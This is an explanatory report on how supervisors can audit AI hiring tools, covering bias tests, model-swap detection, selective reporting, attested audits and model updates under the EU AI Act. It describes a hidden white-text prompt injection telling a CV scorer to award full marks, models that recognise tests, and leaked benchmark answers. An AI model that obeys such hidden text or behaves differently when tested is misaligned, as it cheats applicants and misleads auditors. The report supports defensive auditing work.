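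These models are also several generations old, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use, so the experiment cannot show how large the bias is in today's hiring tools. It does show that a supplier's clean result on a standard bias test can be a poor guide to bias in a product with a different prompt. Similarly, the hiring firm's result for one client may not hold for another, because each uploads its own job advertisements and company text. The firm could repeat its paired test with material from ten varied clients, using about 290 pairs for each. This would require about 5,800 scorings, which is still a modest number for software.

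Earlier tests had missed this bias because their inputs were too simple. Karvonen and Marks found it with more realistic black-box tests, which don't require access to the models' inner workings.

### When the provider trains the model further

Some providers fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples from their own field. A medical software company, for instance, might use several thousand answers written by doctors. The supplier's test results then apply to a model that the provider no longer uses.

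Harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They saved 150 versions during training and gave them 440 requests that a safe model should refuse. In every combination of model and data, the trained versions complied with substantially more of these requests than the original. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 real customer messages about bookings cut the share of clear refusals from 42.6% to below 10%.

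Later studies found that fine-tuning has mixed effects on safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on tasks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science. Only the smallest became more harmful on average. The two largest stayed about as safe as before, and the fourth improved. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medically trained models was consistently safer than the original models, while three others were less safe. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that the same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

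Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same training with different random starting values, one set-up produced models that complied with either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and that an automatic safety checker often marked these answers as harmful. A model that answers this way is useless for conversation, but its answers contain no dangerous advice.

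A provider can't safely assume that fine-tuning leaves safety unchanged or lowers it by a fixed amount, so it has to test the exact version it will sell. If it trains five versions and chooses the one with the best score, it should test that version again on new cases, because the high score may be partly luck. These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which matters for a medical chatbot but is weak evidence of how a model ranks nurses. A firm that fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions would need to repeat its bias tests instead.

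### Limiting what the scorer can see

Test results are more convincing when the system's design also gives a reason to expect them. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The assessors mapped the hiring process to show what information is available at each step and who or what turns it into a decision. They based the map on the provider's documents, a demonstration of the tool and interviews with people at both organisations.

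In this tool, candidates answer written questions in a chat. The tool translates each answer and sends only the translation to a scoring model for that type of question. A weighted sum of the scores determines the candidate's place on the list.

The assessors used this structure to argue that the scoring models had little opportunity to discriminate. Each model receives one translated answer without the candidate's name or the rest of the interview, and translation removes many clues in spelling and grammar. The provider's statistical tests supported the argument, detecting no bias by gender or ethnicity in the most commonly used scoring models. Neither the argument nor the tests required knowledge of what the models had learned in training. But the paper gives no sample size for the tests, so readers cannot tell how small a bias they could have detected.

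The map also showed where the argument fails. The provider sometimes sends interviews to human assessors, who read the whole conversation and can pick up clues about a candidate's background. Recruiters were not told whether a person or a model had produced a score. They also could not change the scores, which made it easier to accept the ranking than to correct it. The provider's own risk assessment focused on the models and did not fully cover either problem.

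The assessors compared three ways the municipality could use the tool: to filter candidates before the usual video interviews, to produce scores for recruiters to consider alongside those interviews, or to replace the interviews. The scoring models would have a limited effect in the first case but could largely decide who was shortlisted in the last. Testing the models alone would give the same result in all three cases.

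This is a single case, and the first author co-owns the auditing firm that the client paid for the assessment. The method still suits a provider that cannot see inside its model, because it relies on information the provider controls. The hiring firm could adopt it by splitting each CV into separate facts, removing names and dates, and having the model score one qualification at a time. It would still have to test for indirect clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of a university's alumni network, some models favoured candidates from historically Black universities. A clue in an answer, such as "after my maternity leave", would also remain after translation.

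### What deeper access adds

Some researchers consider tests from outside inadequate however well the tester designs them. The best-known statement of this view is by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish four kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the tester can see or do | Possible use for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
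| Black-box | Choose inputs and examine outputs | Measure error rates and gaps between groups |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Find CVs on which the model is close to giving a different score |
| White-box | Examine and modify the whole model | Search for the cause of a penalty, or for inputs that make the model fail |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, training data and internal test results | Check whether the model saw the test CVs in training |

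Not everyone uses these terms the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that runs a product on someone else's model and has the prompts and logs but not the model's parameters. The hiring firm is in this position, while an outside regulator typically starts with only black-box access. An audit report should therefore state exactly what the auditors could see.

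Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a system can receive more different inputs than any finite number of tests can cover. Testers must guess which inputs matter, and they can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Testers also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a model is biased but a filter corrects most of its scores, the tester sees only the final scores and may not realise how much they depend on the filter.

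White-box access lets a tester search for failures more directly, by calculating how each small change to an input would affect the output and following the changes that lead towards a failure. It can also provide evidence that a model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If testers can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. A tester could look for an applicant's sex in the same way, although these methods may miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form.

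Internal access can also help fix a fault. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of activity associated with race and gender in four open models, and moved each pattern to a neutral midpoint while the model read a CV. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The hiring firm could not do this with a model it rents through an ordinary interface. It could only change the prompt, which had proved unreliable, or withhold information from the model.

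Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run their analyses on the supplier's computers without copying the model, or by inviting them to a secure room on the supplier's premises. Confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors would add legal protection. These measures are realistic for a few specialised auditors, but not for every small firm that builds on a model.

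### The case for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system and works with any underlying technology. The paper is too confident that such results will match the system's behaviour in practice, since that depends on realistic inputs. But its argument is strong for a product with a narrow, fixed purpose. The hiring tool only scores CVs, and any harm to applicants comes through those scores, whatever happens inside the model. A general chatbot can receive almost any request, so its testers have far more to cover.

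In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, to measure how much access matters for different questions. They varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which closely resembles a bias test. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can calculate the gap from the outputs alone if it has enough of them.

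Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect dishonesty. In one task, a developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different one. Auditors who saw only a yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. In another task, auditors had to recognise lies told by four large language models. Those with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal activity scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer scored 0.92. But auditors with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

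The first two tasks used small models with five input values, so the figures do not apply to a commercial language model that reads CVs. The difference between the tasks probably still holds, because it follows from the questions themselves. The official can measure a gap in interview rates from outside if she has enough data. She has more reason to want internal access if she suspects someone has manipulated the answers.

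Data can be harder to obtain than access to the model. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that auditors often struggle to get enough good-quality data. To compare 1,450 real men with 1,450 real women, the hiring firm needs CVs and outcomes from its clients, who may have deleted them or may refuse to share them. To study ethnicity or disability, it also needs sensitive information that many applicants never gave. An official checking whether the tool discriminates should usually ask for these records before asking for the model's parameters.

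Her priorities would change if she were worried about deliberate attacks. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the model to award full marks. Ordinary CVs rarely contain such text, so 3,000 clean tests would provide almost no evidence about this risk, and a trick that works can spread quickly among applicants. With white-box access, specialists can search systematically for wording that succeeds. As a partial substitute, the firm can test its tool with attacks that researchers developed on open models, since these sometimes also work on closed ones, as Casper and colleagues point out. It can also remove hidden text before the model reads a CV. If the attacks fail, however, the firm cannot use the rule of three to quantify the remaining risk, because attackers do not choose their wording at random.

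## How can a supervisor tell that test results are genuine?

Suppose the official orders the hiring firm to repeat its test, and a month later the firm sends her a report on 3,000 CVs without a single error. By the rule of three, the tool's error rate would be below 0.1%. But that holds only if the report fully describes a fair test of the product that clients use, and the official was not there when the firm ran it. She has four reasons for doubt:

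- the model behind the test may not be the one that now scores applicants
- the firm may have run other tests and left out their results
- the tool may behave differently when someone is testing it
- the test CVs, or texts very like them, may have been in the model's training data

Most of these problems can arise without any dishonesty by the firm, since the supplier controls the model and its training data.

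### Checking which model is answering

The hiring firm pays for a specific model but receives only text. The company that runs the model could save money by compressing it or sending some requests to a cheaper one, and a technical fault could have a similar effect.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check. The tester sends the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies give different answers. The tester therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. For each pair of answers to a prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simplified form, she then calculates

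*D* = average agreement within source A + average agreement within source B − 2 × average agreement between A and B

If answers from the same source agree in 20 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree in only 14, *D* is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. For identical models, it would be close to zero. The tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates *D* to see how large it can become by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a value as large as the original, she concludes that the sources differ.

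With about 250 answers from each source, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time in a harder version of the task, but detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published model. Compression or technical settings can also cause such differences, so these services had not necessarily swapped the model.

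Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 services at three of them, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. The study excluded official interfaces and documented cloud services, which a careful firm would use, and there seems to be no comparable figure for those. Faults do occur in official services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

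A swap that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the method of Gao and colleagues did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version. Later methods have improved on this. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for the different settings that honest services use, then counts the answers that still look unusual for the named model. When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 honest services. A supervisor would particularly want to know about a swap to the previous release of the same model, but in one set-up the method never detected this when a tenth of the answers came from that release.

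The official cannot use *API-TAIL* on a closed model, because it requires the model's parameters. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) requires only a trusted service that runs the same model. The tester asks for random numbers or strings, which each model produces with its own biases. When 30% of requests had gone to another model, the method detected this with 80 queries in 85% of cases on average, with 1.7% false alarms. This average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. Smaller shares of swapped requests take more queries to detect. In an easier version of the task, about 8 queries were enough when the share was 40%, but 64 were needed when it was 5%.

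If the firm rents its model through a cloud company, the official could use the supplier's own interface as the trusted service. If it rents directly from the supplier, she can only compare the model's outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts for which a model finds two next words almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it picks. They tried this on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method of its kind. Some interfaces also show the probability of each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tester can use these probabilities to detect a single step of further training. Both methods require a baseline, so the firm should record one on the day it runs its risk tests.

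The official must also be able to send her own prompts to the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many verification methods assume access that outside auditors of hosted models lack. The hiring tool accepts only CVs and job descriptions, so the firm would have to let her use the account through which its product calls the model. If she finds a difference, she would have to repeat the CV test to learn whether it harms applicants, because a compressed model may read foreign diplomas as well as the original.

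### Results that the firm left out

A tool that misreads 1% of CVs has about a 5% chance of reading 300 of them without an error. If the firm runs 20 such tests on different CVs, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one test with no errors. It could truthfully report only that test and claim an error rate below 1%, although it had probably seen about 60 errors in 6,000 CVs.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in research, where a team might run three studies and publish only the one with a positive result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, counts selective testing and disclosure among the flaws of AI companies' reports. No reliable figure exists for how often this happens, because unreported tests leave few traces. The closest measurement is of incomplete reporting, in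 *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which examines 180 cases where a model's developer and an outside evaluator had both published a result on the same benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators supplied only 16.6% of them on average.

Inspecting a finished model more closely may not reveal that the developer selected it for its own benefit. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) considered a developer that could choose among many equally accurate models and kept the one whose decisions suited it. Of the forms of disclosure they compared, only a plan registered in advance exposed the choice. Even disclosing the training data and code was not enough, because the chosen model really does come from them.

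The hiring firm could send the authority such a plan before it starts testing. The plan would state how many CVs the firm will use, where they come from, how it will count errors and what result would be a failure. Article 9 already requires the firm to define its metrics and thresholds beforehand, so sending a dated copy would take very little extra work.

A complete log of test runs, including abandoned ones, would let the official check whether the firm kept to the plan. The firm could leave runs out of the log too, but she can compare it with the invoices from the firm's supplier, which bills for every request. Before the tool goes on sale, nearly all those requests are for tests or development, so the invoices provide an independent count. If the log lists 3,000 requests and the invoices show 60,000, the official can ask what the others were for.

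She can also repeat some of the tests herself. Suppose the file contains 40 results, four of which could not be reproduced. If she picks ten at random and reruns those tests, she has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. She should choose which tests to rerun only after the firm has submitted its file.

Her best evidence would come from CVs that the firm has never seen. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a company can always manipulate an audit if it knows the data the auditor will use to judge it. Confidential test CVs prevent this, but each use exposes them to the firm and its supplier. An authority that inspects many hiring tools would therefore need a large stock of CVs and someone to keep replacing them.

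### Different behaviour under test

A product may respond differently in a test than in normal use because someone designed it to, or because the model detects the test from clues in the prompt.

The risk of deliberate alteration is greatest when a provider sets up a special interface for auditors, because its answers may differ from those customers receive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a bias test is harder to manipulate when the groups it compares are large and similar in size, because the provider would have to alter more answers to hide a gap. The auditor can also mix in check questions for which she already knows the model's usual answers. If the provider altered a random 5% of all answers, and the auditor recognised every altered answer to a check question, 60 check questions would give her a 95% chance of finding at least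 one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For the hiring tool, the check questions could be CVs that it had already scored for a real client.

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7, where random guessing would score 0.5.

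It is less clear whether models act on this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier research in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions. Other work found that a model's behaviour changed little when it stated that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates recognising a test from changing behaviour because of it, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they confuse the two. The evidence so far justifies making tests look like normal use, but not dismissing all test results.

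Making a test look like real use is easier with the hiring tool than with a chatbot, because all the tool's requests have the same form. The official can upload realistic CVs through an ordinary client account, which gives the model few clues that it is being tested. She can then compare her results with the tool's logs. If CVs with foreign diplomas uploaded by real clients scored much lower than similar CVs in her test, she would have reason to investigate further.

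### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, some of which contain published test questions. The questions also appear in blog posts and teaching materials, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains, and some developers add them to the training data on purpose to raise their models' scores. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and artificially generated examples may still lead a model to the answer.

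Recent evidence suggests that leaks have become more serious. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an AI agent stated hidden test requirements that it had not been given in 23% of its attempts. Its predecessor had never done so. The paper also reports experiments with four public models on 20 benchmarks. After seeing a few test questions, some models wrote out other complete questions from the same benchmark, along with the answers.

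*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an adjusted score that counts every leaked question as wrong. Suppose the tool reads 990 of 1,000 test CVs correctly, and 100 of those 990 turn out to have leaked. The adjusted score is 89% instead of 99%. This is a worst case, since the tool might have read some of the 100 correctly anyway. If the official removed the leaked CVs instead, she would get 890 out of 900, or 98.9%. That is a better estimate of the tool's accuracy, provided she has found all the leaks and the remaining CVs are as difficult as the leaked ones.

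Public benchmarks are more likely to leak than a small firm's own CVs, so the official should be most sceptical when the firm relies on its supplier's published scores. For the firm's own test, she can ask when each CV was written, whether it ever appeared online, and whether the firm had already used it to improve the prompt.

### Proof from protected hardware

A supplier may refuse to hand over its model, while an auditor refuses to reveal her test. Both could use a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how this could work:

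1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and test data.
2. The protected environment starts, and its chip signs a record of the software it has loaded. The supplier and the auditor check the signature with the hardware maker's public key.
3. The supplier encrypts the model and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test. Only the protected environment can decrypt them.
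4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the test program and the data, and publishes the statement in a public log. Any change to the model would give it a different fingerprint.
6. When the model later serves users, it runs in a protected environment again, which compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

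Schnabl and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their environment did not support the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models, so they used ordinary processors and compressed the model to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU, and took about 100 times as long. At those prices, a test with 3,000 CVs of 1,500 tokens each would cost about $260 instead of $5, which an authority could afford. The compression is a bigger drawback because it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so results from the compressed model would not describe the full model.

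Newer GPUs have protection built in, which avoids most of the slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on one of them. Protection reduced its output by 15% when it handled a single request, and by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. Large models are harder to protect because they run on several GPUs together, and Schnabl and colleagues said in 2025 that this kind of protection did not support that. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such protected environments before.

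### Proof from cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret numbers or relying on a hardware maker. *NanoZK* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The supplier first publishes a "commitment", a fingerprint that ties it to one set of parameters without disclosing them. The model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and for each layer the supplier produces a proof that the committed parameters turned the layer's input into its output. The auditor checks that the commitment belongs to the named model and that every proof is valid.

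The proofs take a long time to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. A model takes one step for every token it writes, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would need about 18 days, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much shorter times for the parts of the calculation that it covers, ranging for a 512-token text from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. If each CV fitted into 512 tokens and the model needed only one step to score it, 3,000 proofs for the larger model would take about four and a half days. That might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for everyday use, and leading commercial models are far larger.

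*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the time to milliseconds by checking only a few randomly chosen paths through the calculation. The paper tests the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. The method reliably detects only a substitute that behaves very differently from the named model, and it reveals some of the model's internal values, which a supplier may not accept.

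### What the proof leaves open

The main weakness of any such proof is that it cannot show whether the test was the right one. The hiring firm could have had its name test certified in protected hardware, with a perfect record of the model, the 200 CVs and the result, and the test still would not have revealed that the tool marked down applicants with career gaps. The official has to judge the choice of test herself, from what she knows about hiring.

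A proof may also cover only the supplier's model, in which case the firm could change its prompt or its sorting rule without affecting the model's fingerprint. The firm would have to include its own software in the protected environment, or the official would have to check that software separately. A certified result also doesn't show how many other tests the firm ran, unless every run goes into the log automatically. If the test CVs had leaked into the training data, the proof would certify a misleading score.

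For a hiring tool, these technologies are therefore less urgent than registered plans and fresh CVs, which an authority can use now without the supplier's cooperation. They are most useful when a supplier tests its own model and thousands of companies rely on the result.

### How far a conclusion rests on the company's word

An official who has used some of these methods still has to say how certain her conclusion is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that make the most advanced models. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust:

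| Level | Duration and access | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through an interface and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal information, test logs and staff interviews | That the samples they check are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
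| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions | That their monitoring systems work and nobody has compromised them | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little: the methods should expose even well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 addresses two of the official's doubts. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, which can expose selective reporting, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

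The levels describe audits of whole companies, so they do not fit a small product exactly. A determined official could come close to AAL-2 for the hiring firm's own work, because she can demand its documents and test data, visit its offices, rerun its tests and, under certain conditions, read its code. A firm with a few engineers and one product should cost far less to examine than a large AI company. She would usually fall short even of AAL-1 for the model, since auditors at that level can try several versions of a model, switch some safeguards off and read internal documents about it. The AI Office could give her more information, but it would largely repeat what the supplier had told the Office.

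Giving the whole product the lower of the two grades would give companies a reason to open their records, but almost every product built on a closed model would get the same low grade, however well its provider had tested it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a scheme of this kind, in which the whole system gets the lowest rating if assessors lack adequate access to any stage of its development.

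The official would do better to grade each conclusion separately by how much it depends on the companies' word. If she uploads 3,000 fresh CVs through a client account and finds no errors, her estimate of that day's error rate hardly depends on either company's word. To conclude that the model has not changed since the firm's own test, she relies partly on statistical comparison and partly on the supplier. To accept that a collection of CVs was not in the training data, she relies on the supplier alone, so her decision should depend as little as possible on conclusions of this kind.

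She could rely less on the supplier if independent auditors examined the model once for everyone who builds on it. For a supplier with 1,000 business customers, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost $1,000 per customer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers should not be able to block publication of such findings. It cites as a precedent the *Frontier Risk Report* by the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for the report, and METR did not need their approval to publish it. Developers could still remove narrowly defined secrets, and the evaluators would state whether the missing passages affected their conclusions. To be useful for the hiring tool, the audit would also have to name the exact version of the model and cover ordinary failures, such as misreading foreign qualifications, as well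 as catastrophic risks.

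## What happens when the model changes after the system has been assessed?

Suppose the supplier announces in September 2028 that it will replace the model behind the hiring tool with a newer version. The firm's error rates, bias tests and risk register describe the old model. If the replacement counts as a "substantial modification", the AI Act treats the tool as a new system, and the firm must carry out a new conformity assessment.

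### When an update makes a new system

A substantial modification is a change after sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. The hiring tool still ranks applicants, so its purpose stays the same. The tool's provider must determine whether the new model affects compliance and whether the switch was foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

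Recital 128 of the EU AI Act covers any unforeseen change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Almost every new model would qualify, because nobody can rule out an effect before testing. The definition itself is narrower because it requires that compliance actually be affected, and a recital cannot override it. But the firm would have to run its tests to find out whether compliance was affected, so in practice much depends on which changes it foresaw in the first assessment.

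*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through a similar case. A retailer buys a tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider. He also describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether each is substantial. The last column below suggests what the vendor could have assessed in advance.

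| Change | Why it could matter | What the first assessment could have covered |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs | The full range of jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between groups | Regular retraining, with a limit on the shift |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist, although the code is the same | A tested range of settings |
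| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model with a newer version | Predictive accuracy changes significantly | Replacement of the model, with tests and limits |

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start, because the provider has to test more settings, but it can prevent repeated assessments later. This gives the hiring firm a reason to write "the supplier may update the model from time to time" in its file and treat every later version as foreseen, even though that sentence sets no limits on an update's effects. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance, and Schnurr adds that they must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The same logic should apply when the supplier replaces the model, although this is not continued learning.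 The firm has foreseen a new version only if it stated beforehand what results that version must achieve.

A supplier might also change the model without telling anyone. The definition does not depend on who makes the change, so the tool could become a new system without any action by the firm. The better reading is that the supplier changed its own model, and the firm remains responsible for having connected its product to a model that could change without notice. The firm might argue that the supplier has become the provider, since a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on that role, but this would make the supplier responsible for thousands of products it has never seen.

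A new assessment can build on the earlier one. Schnurr cites the Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests of anything the modification does not affect. The hiring firm would do the new assessment itself. A company that sells diagnosis software may need a notified body to assess its product again, so it has more to gain from planning for new versions.

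Replacing a model could also end the exemption for a tool that was already on the market when the duties began, if the switch counts as a significant change to the tool's design. Such a tool may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case its provider cannot rely on one that allowed for the new model. A supplier that retires an old model could therefore bring many exempt products under the Act at once.

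The effects of small updates can add up. Suppose the firm accepts any new version that lowers the scores of applicants with career gaps by no more than one point from the previous version. Five updates could lower those scores by five points without breaking the rule. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' work. The firm can avoid most of that work by comparing each new version with the original assessment results as well as with the previous version.

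The Commission plans to publish guidelines on substantial modification but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

### How a permitted update can disturb other systems

Schnurr's hospital example shows why checking one system at a time may not be enough. The hospital uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and takes A's rating into account. After the operation, System C monitors patients and raises an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

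The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive ratings outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

Suppose A used to rate 40 of every 100 patients over 75 as high-risk and now rates 30. Ten of every 100 then move to C's looser alarm limits, so C warns staff later if their condition worsens. The new ratings may better predict what happens in surgery, but C's vendor chose the alarm limits for the old groups. Nobody has changed C, and its vendor may not know that A has changed.

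A model change could cause a similar problem in the hiring tool. If the new model scores every applicant five points lower, the ranking stays the same. But a client that automatically rejects everyone below 70 will now reject people who would have scored between 70 and 74 under the old model.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The vendor of System A can do this only if it knows which systems use its ratings, and Schnurr finds little in the Act about how companies should notify each other of changes. The hospital is best placed to keep a list of these connections, since it set them up. Before accepting the update, it could run both versions of System A on past patients' records and count how many patients would move to a different alarm limit.

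### What the provider can do before switching

Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. The hiring firm should always do this so that it can decide when to switch, though this works only as long as the supplier still offers the old version and does not replace it without notice. A firm that keeps an old version for too long also keeps that version's known faults and security weaknesses.

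Eventually the supplier retires the version. In its developer documentation in 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave about three months' notice when it announced the end of GPT-4.5 Preview in April 2025. Suppliers can change such policies, so the firm should write a notice period into its contract.

Sixty days is short for a small company. Two people working full-time need about 25 days to check the tool's reading of 3,000 CVs, a total of 250 hours' work. If the new version fails, the firm has to test again, and the two rounds of checking take 50 days. That leaves ten days to find the fault, correct its prompt and collect new CVs.

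The firm can save time by first running the old test CVs through both versions. Suppose the two versions extract different facts from 200 of 3,000 CVs. People have already checked the old version's answers, so they need to review only those 200, which takes about 17 hours. They find 12 CVs that only the new version misread and three that only the old version misread. If the versions were equally reliable, the chance of the new one making at least 12 of these 15 errors would be less than 2%, so the firm should investigate before it switches.

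Even after a good result, the firm needs to test the new version on fresh CVs and repeat the bias tests. It should set the conditions for switching in advance, starting with the two error thresholds in its risk register, and should have to show that the new version meets them. If a rule blocked the switch only when a test proved the new version worse, almost any version could pass a small test.

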